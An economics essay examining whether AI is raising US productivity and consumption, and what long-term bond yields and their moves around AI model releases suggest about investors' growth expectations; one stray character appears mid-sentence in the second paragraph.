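Household spending grew by around 4 percent a year, much faster than pay, so wages can't explain the growth. By Baker's figures, total pay and benefits rose by only 0.9 percent over the year after inflation. This matches BLS figures, which show real hourly compensation up 0.7 percent and hours up 0.2 percent. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Models of automation predict a falling share, but it had been drifting down since long before generative AI.

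Baker thinks that richer households are spending some of their stock market gains, and 牛 also describes these households as the main force behind the rise in spending. Economists call this the wealth effect. When share prices rise, shareholders feel able to save less of their income, even if they don't sell.

Suppose enthusiasm about AI has added $10 trillion to the value of American households' shares, and that they spend an extra 3 cents a year for each dollar of new wealth. That comes to $300 billion a year, or about 1.4 percent of consumption. If spending takes two years to adjust, consumption growth is 0.7 points higher in each of those years, even if AI hasn't made any workers more productive. Growth then returns to normal unless share prices keep rising. If share prices fall back, the extra spending probably disappears too.

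Both numbers in this example are assumptions, and Baker does not estimate the size of the effect either. There are other explanations for the spending. Kansas Press Association's *US economy heats up on AI investment, consumer spending* (2026) attributes it to tax cuts and refunds. Households have also been drawing on savings. The saving rate fell to 3.6 percent of after-tax income in September, then rose to 4.1 percent in October, when spending stalled. A low saving rate is consistent with the wealth effect, but also with families struggling to keep up with prices, and the totals can't show which families were saving less.

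Still, the wealth effect probably accounts for some of the rise, which makes consumption a poor test of whether AI has raised productivity. Share prices depend on the profits investors expect from AI, so households that spend more because of those prices are consuming part of a gain that has not arrived yet. Their early spending will have been justified if the gain eventually arrives. In the meantime, with firms also investing heavily, many of the extra goods come from abroad. Baker puts the inflation-adjusted trade deficit at an annual rate of $1.32 trillion, close to the record set when importers stocked up ahead of tariffs in early 2025.

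### The case that AI is already raising productivity

Some economists see signs of AI's effect in the recent data. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that since generative AI arrived, productivity in the information sector, which includes software publishers and web companies, has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. One would expect AI to affect this sector first, because programmers adopted it early and use it heavily.

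Both the timing and the industry fit an effect of AI, which makes this the best evidence for one in official data. The effect on the whole economy could still be small. The information sector produces about 5 percent of GDP, so if its annual productivity growth rose by 6 percentage points, national productivity growth would rise by 0.3 points.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from using AI and how much from selling it. Carollo and colleagues find that companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's sales. A company with a few thousand employees and billions of dollars in revenue raises the industry's output per worker even if no other company changes how it works. Something similar happened in the computer boom, when the gains were concentrated in the industries that made information technology. Any productivity figure for software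 also depends on price indexes like the one BEA has just revised.

Managers report more positive effects from AI than the statistics show. The executives in Baslandze and colleagues' survey say that AI has made their firms more productive and expect larger gains to come, but the measured gains are smaller than the ones they perceive. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. In *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying*, Pethokoukis (2026) agrees that AI has done little for national productivity yet, but expects businesses to be eager to announce it when their AI investments pay off. However, a company whose shareholders want to hear about AI has a reason to mention it whether or not its investments have paid off.

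Managers may be right about the gains they perceive, despite the gap between those and measured gains. Baslandze and colleagues find that the gains come mainly from innovation and from attracting demand, and less from cutting costs. Such gains may not show up in national figures, since price indexes can miss improvements in products and firms often win customers from one another. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out a different weakness in some estimates based on time saved, which assume that workers put all the time they save to productive use.

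### Could reorganisation be hiding the gains?

The more ambitious argument is that productivity statistics look weak because firms are preparing for AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve because measured productivity dips before it rises.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. The firm takes five of them off their usual jobs to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 95 while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent. The five are building something valuable, as they would be if they were building a machine, but the accounts leave it out because nobody sells the new way of working. When the redesign is finished, the five go back to their jobs and the firm produces 110 units a year. Measured productivity rises by 16 percent, although the true improvement is 10 percent.

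Some of this is probably happening, since firms had to reorganise to use electricity and computers and will likely have to do the same for AI. It is unclear whether there is enough of it to hide a large gain.

Reorganisation holds down measured growth only while firms are doing more of it each year. If the firm in the example kept five people on the redesign permanently, its measured productivity would be lower but would no longer be falling. Hiding one percentage point of productivity growth in each of three years would require unrecorded investment across the economy to rise by 1 percent of output every year. By the third year, that would be about 3 percent of GDP, or nearly $1 trillion a year. Firms are unlikely to be putting that much effort into reorganising around a technology that most of them use lightly or not at all. A hidden gain of two or three tenths of a percentage point a year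 is much more plausible.

Another difficulty is that the argument gives no date for the upturn. It predicts weak figures now and strong figures later, but figures would also be weak now if AI did little. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells 2026) quotes Brynjolfsson as saying that we are creating "the potential to have massive productivity gains", a claim compatible with almost any data from this year.

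### Figures that would tell the readings apart

National productivity growth varies too much from year to year to reveal a modest effect of AI soon. Suppose annual growth typically differs from its trend by 1.2 percentage points for reasons unrelated to AI. Averaging over several years reduces this noise, but slowly. Economists would need about 23 years of data for AI's effect to be twice as large as the remaining noise if AI adds half a point to annual growth, and 6 years if it adds one point. If it adds 2 points, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, two years would be enough. Economists can therefore soon use national figures to confirm or rule out the most dramatic forecasts, but they need other evidence to distinguish an effect of 0.1 points from one of 0.5.

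Comparing industries should show sooner whether productivity gains come from using AI or producing it. If they come from using it, growth should speed up in law, accounting, insurance and other industries that buy AI, in rough proportion to how much work they do with it. If the gains stay in software and chips, they more likely come from producing AI. This comparison needs data on AI use and growth from the same period. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, a BEA study, compares AI use by state and industry in 2025 and 2026 with economic performance from 2016 to 2024. Most of that performance came before the AI use, so a link between the two would be better evidence of which industries take up AI than of how AI affects them.

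Comparing countries is another way to separate the channels. Firms in Britain, Germany and Australia can use the same AI models as American firms, without as large a construction boom at home. If productivity growth sped up in all of these countries at about the same time, and most in the industries that use AI heavily, data-centre building could not be the cause.

To test for hidden investment, statisticians could ask firms how many hours their staff spend on retraining, redesigning work and preparing data. The J-curve predicts that productivity will rise most, a few years later, at firms that spent many hours on this in 2025 and 2026. If the hours are few, or productivity at those firms never rises more than at others, the statistics probably did not miss a large gain.

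The best evidence on consumption would be household spending after a long fall in AI share prices. Spending should weaken within a year or two if it depended on the wealth effect, but hold up if it depended on higher productivity. If productivity is the cause, real pay should also be growing, unless nearly all the gains are going to the owners of capital. Hourly pay grew by 0.7 percent in a year when productivity grew by 2.4 percent, so there is little sign so far that AI is raising workers' consumption.

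## What bond prices say about expected consumption growth

National accounts record only past consumption, but long-term interest rates may reflect how fast investors expect consumption to grow. People who buy a thirty-year bond have to guess how much they will need the money in thirty years, which depends on how rich they expect to be then. They have reason to guess carefully because they lose money if they are wrong.

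### How far rates would have to rise

People who expect to be much richer later want to spend some of that income now, so they borrow more or save less. This pushes up real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). By the Euler equation, each extra percentage point of expected consumption growth adds θ points to the real rate, where θ measures aversion to uneven consumption. With θ at 2 and impatience (z) at 1 percent, as before, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 10 percent would lift the real rate by 16 points, from 5 to 21 percent. If θ were 1, the rate would rise by 8 points.

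Long-term bond yields should rise before growth speeds up. A bond's yield is the average yearly return to someone who holds it to maturity, which is roughly the average of the one-year rates over its life. If everyone knew that consumption would grow by 2 percent a year for ten years and then by 10 percent a year for twenty, the thirty-year real yield would immediately rise to almost 16 percent.

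Fear of extinction would also raise real interest rates, because people save less when they may not live to spend the money. A 1 percent yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to the real rate, and so does a 1 percent yearly chance of abundance so great that money stops mattering.

### Low rates as evidence against imminent transformation

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Real interest rates at horizons of thirty to fifty years were low, although the prospect of either explosive growth or extinction should make them high. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

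If investors were wrong, others could profit by betting against long-term bonds. A bond that makes a single payment in thirty years loses about half its price when its real yield rises from 2.5 to 5 percent. The potential for such profits is a good reason to take low rates seriously. However, the bet pays off early only if other investors soon change their minds. Those who have to wait for the growth itself get the money when they are already rich and extra money is less useful to them, and they get no benefit from it if humanity goes extinct.

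The argument also requires real rates to follow growth in practice. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the paper that grew out of the post, Chow and his co-authors compared countries and found that medium-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth and where growth later turns out to be faster. Earlier research, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or even negative relationship. The comparison supports the positive relationship the argument predicts, but data from ordinary times can't show how real rates would respond to growth of 10 or 30 percent.

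Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The Euler equation assumes that extra money matters less as people get richer. But if AI leads to treatments that add decades of healthy life, people may want to save for them, which could keep real rates low despite rapid growth.

### What a yield of 2.5 percent leaves open

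At the end of 2025, thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5 percent above inflation, about one percentage point more than in early 2023. In the Mercatus Center's March 2026 interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

The rise in yields since 2023 is hard to interpret. If θ is 2, it would correspond to an extra half a percentage point of expected growth a year. But Lustig (2026) argues in *America's Risky Debt* that investors now pay a smaller premium for the safety of US government bonds, which raises yields even if nobody expects faster growth.

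The level of real yields is also hard to interpret. With the parameters above, a real yield of 2.5 percent implies consumption growth of 0.75 percent a year, far below the historical 2 percent. Growth of 2 percent would imply a yield of 5 percent, so the equation is off by 2.5 points in ordinary times and can't provide a precise forecast.

Yields can also be low even if there is a fair chance of very fast growth. If growth speeds up that much, investors will be rich and a bond's payment will matter little to them, so they value the bond mostly for what it pays if growth stays slow. The table uses the earlier example, in which growth either stays at 2 percent or rises to 10 percent after ten years.

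| Chance of fast growth | Thirty-year real yield | Average growth investors expect | Growth that the equation infers from the yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 5.7% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 7.2% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 11.6% | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 15.7% | 7.3% | 7.3% |

A 20 percent chance of very fast growth, the break-even probability in Moll's bet, raises the yield by only 0.7 percentage points. Low real yields are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of very fast growth, but weak evidence that they consider it very unlikely.

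### Yields around new AI models

Looking at changes in yields avoids some of these problems, because the equation's error on one day is probably about the same a few weeks later. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 15 releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. They compared yields 15 trading days before each release with yields 15 trading days after it.

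Yields on most US government bonds fell by a median of more than 0.1 percentage points, and yields on corporate and inflation-protected bonds fell too. Andrews said in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* that this was very surprising, because he had thought growth expectations might be rising.

To check whether chance could explain the result, they repeated the calculation for 5,000 sets of random dates. The probability of a result this extreme by chance was about 4 percent for thirty-year government bonds and 15 percent for ten-year bonds. Yields fell unusually often around releases, but their moves were no larger than usual.

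The paper interprets the fall using a version of the Euler equation. With θ at 2, the fall implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or the end of scarcity) by 0.2 percentage points, or did some mixture of the two. The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI*, had smaller figures because the calculation used the wrong sample. In an October 2025 article for Project Syndicate, Andrews and Farboodi wrote that investors seemed "unconvinced that AI will generate sustained or widespread growth".

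These effects are implausibly large when added up. Over 15 releases, expected growth would have fallen by about 1.6 points, most of the usual 2 percent. The yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 3.1 points, so it must have been at least 3.1 percent at the start. That chance alone would have added 3.1 points to real yields in early 2023, when the thirty-year yield was only about 1.5 percent. Some of the periods around releases overlap, so the sums are rough, but correcting for the overlap would hardly make them believable.

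### Thirty releases, and a different interpretation

Andrews and Farboodi revised the paper in July 2026. It now covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. More than half of the dates are in 2025, so Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the effects of releases that came close together. Average falls again exceed 0.1 points at some maturities.

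They also divide the releases by how forecasts on the site Metaculus changed around them. The median predicted date for general AI moved earlier around 17 releases, which they count as good news about AI progress, and later around 13. The table shows the probability of results at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields, corrected for testing many bonds at once. The first test uses random dates. The second shifts the whole series of yields forwards or backwards in time, to account for patterns in when companies release models.

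| | Random dates, 15 days each side | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All releases | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Good news about progress | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Bad news about progress | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A clear result for good news and none for bad news does not by itself prove that the two differ. A more direct test is whether yields fell most when forecasts moved earliest. They tended to over the shorter period, with a rank correlation of 0.50 for ten-year government bonds. Over the longer period, the correlation was 0.15, which could easily be chance.

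Yields did not rise around the 13 bad-news releases, which is surprising if good news lowers yields. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not entirely bad news. The forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040 still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

The timing is also puzzling, because yields start falling 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Some outsiders test models early, but METR, for example, received GPT-4.5 only seven days ahead. For leaks to explain the early fall, information would have to reach bond traders sooner than that, so other news may explain part of it. No single release accounts for the result, though it loses statistical significance if certain pairs or groups of three releases are left out.

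The interpretation has changed more than the numbers. Under the old interpretation, the revised estimates imply that each release lowers expected consumption growth by 0.05 points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.1. The revised paper treats this as one of several possible interpretations, some of which allow expected growth to rise while yields fall. Andrews and Farboodi say their data cannot determine which is correct.

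There is evidence that changing odds of extinction or abundance do not fully explain the changes in bond prices. Ordinary and inflation-protected bonds would both become worthless after either event, so a change in the odds should move their prices by the same proportion. But at long maturities, the ratio between the two prices changed, though this result is only marginally significant.

### Better public finances

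In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, the economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron propose that good news about AI makes government debt safer. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises slightly faster than GDP, while most spending barely responds. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4 percent, and lower yields by about 0.7 points. (The post also gives 1.01 points for the same scenario.)

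Around 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points over fifteen days. Under this explanation, investors would have had to raise expected growth by an estimated just over 0.01 points per release, which is much easier to believe than a cut of 0.1 points.

Other prices give less support to the idea that government debt became safer. If it had, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi find little change in its price. The gap between corporate and government yields should also have widened around good news, unless companies became safer to the same degree, but it did not widen. Congress could also use the extra revenue to cut taxes instead of reducing debt, as it did after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

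### Gains that go to a few owners

The Euler equation treats the country as one household. But in one model that Andrews and Farboodi discuss, AI makes the owners of risky assets richer, while the people whose saving determines bond yields expect to be worse off.

Suppose owners account for 40 percent of consumption and expect their consumption to grow by 6 percent a year, while everyone else expects a decline of 0.5 percent. Total consumption then grows by 2.1 percent, slightly faster than usual. If only the non-owners' saving determines the real rate, and z and θ are as before, the rate falls from 5 percent to zero. Owners would want to borrow heavily at that rate, so the explanation works only if something prevents them from doing so.

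Farboodi told MIT Sloan that such an explanation would fit the 2025 results, but that there was no specific evidence for it. If it is right, falling yields are a bad sign for most households' consumption, even if the national average grows faster.

In a related model, yields can fall without anyone becoming poorer. Rich people save a larger share of their wealth, so when AI raises share prices, they buy more bonds and yields fall. But neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of the chip maker Nvidia behaved very differently around the 30 releases than around random dates, so shareholders had no obvious jump in wealth to save.

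### Saving out of caution

Uncertainty alone can lower yields, because people save more when they might end up poor. Suppose AI news makes it equally likely that annual consumption growth will be one percentage point higher or lower for the next thirty years. Expected growth is unchanged, but with θ at 2, the ten-year real yield falls by 0.2 percentage points and the thirty-year yield by almost 0.6.

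Uncertainty about long-run growth should therefore lower the longest yields most. Andrews and Farboodi find no such pattern, and conclude that this uncertainty contributed little to the fall in yields. Their test cannot detect an increase in how much consumption varies from year to year, since that would lower all yields equally. But to explain the fall, the typical yearly variation would have to rise implausibly far, for example from 2 percent to about 12 percent after 30 releases.

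### Open and closed models

Nearly all the releases in these studies are closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and covered 24 closed and 23 open releases. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 points around the median closed release and rose by about 0.1 around the median open one. Across all releases, the change was close to zero.

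This would remove the problem of implausibly large totals, since the two effects roughly cancel out. It might also fit the ownership explanation, if investors expect closed models to enrich a few companies and open models to spread the gains. Björkegren finds that a model's performance does not explain the difference, and among open models, neither does being made by a Chinese laboratory.

But Björkegren also finds no meaningful difference between releases that moved AI forecasts earlier and those that moved them later. That difference is the main new result in Andrews and Farboodi's revision. Researchers can divide a few dozen releases in many ways, and some divisions will look striking by chance. The many models released in 2026 offer a better test of both patterns, because the researchers proposed the patterns before seeing most of that year's data.

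### Bonds and data centres

*What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses a model to argue that technology companies' spending on AI, together with industry forecasts, implies high expected GDP growth, though with large uncertainty. This can be consistent with the bond evidence, because a data centre can earn large profits for its owners even when most households expect to consume little more.

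Bond prices make it hard to argue that investors as a group expect explosive consumption growth within thirty years. But they are too imprecise to show whether investors expect an extra 0.1 or 0.5 percentage points of growth, because changes in government borrowing or the demand for safe assets can easily move yields by as much. The falls in yields around model releases suggest that investors pay attention to AI, but they are weak evidence that investors expect lower consumption growth, because many other explanations remain.

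A large rise in real yields would be more informative, especially if it occurred in many countries at once and the cost of insuring government debt did not rise to match. Concern about American public finances could not easily explain such a rise, though heavy borrowing to build data centres might.
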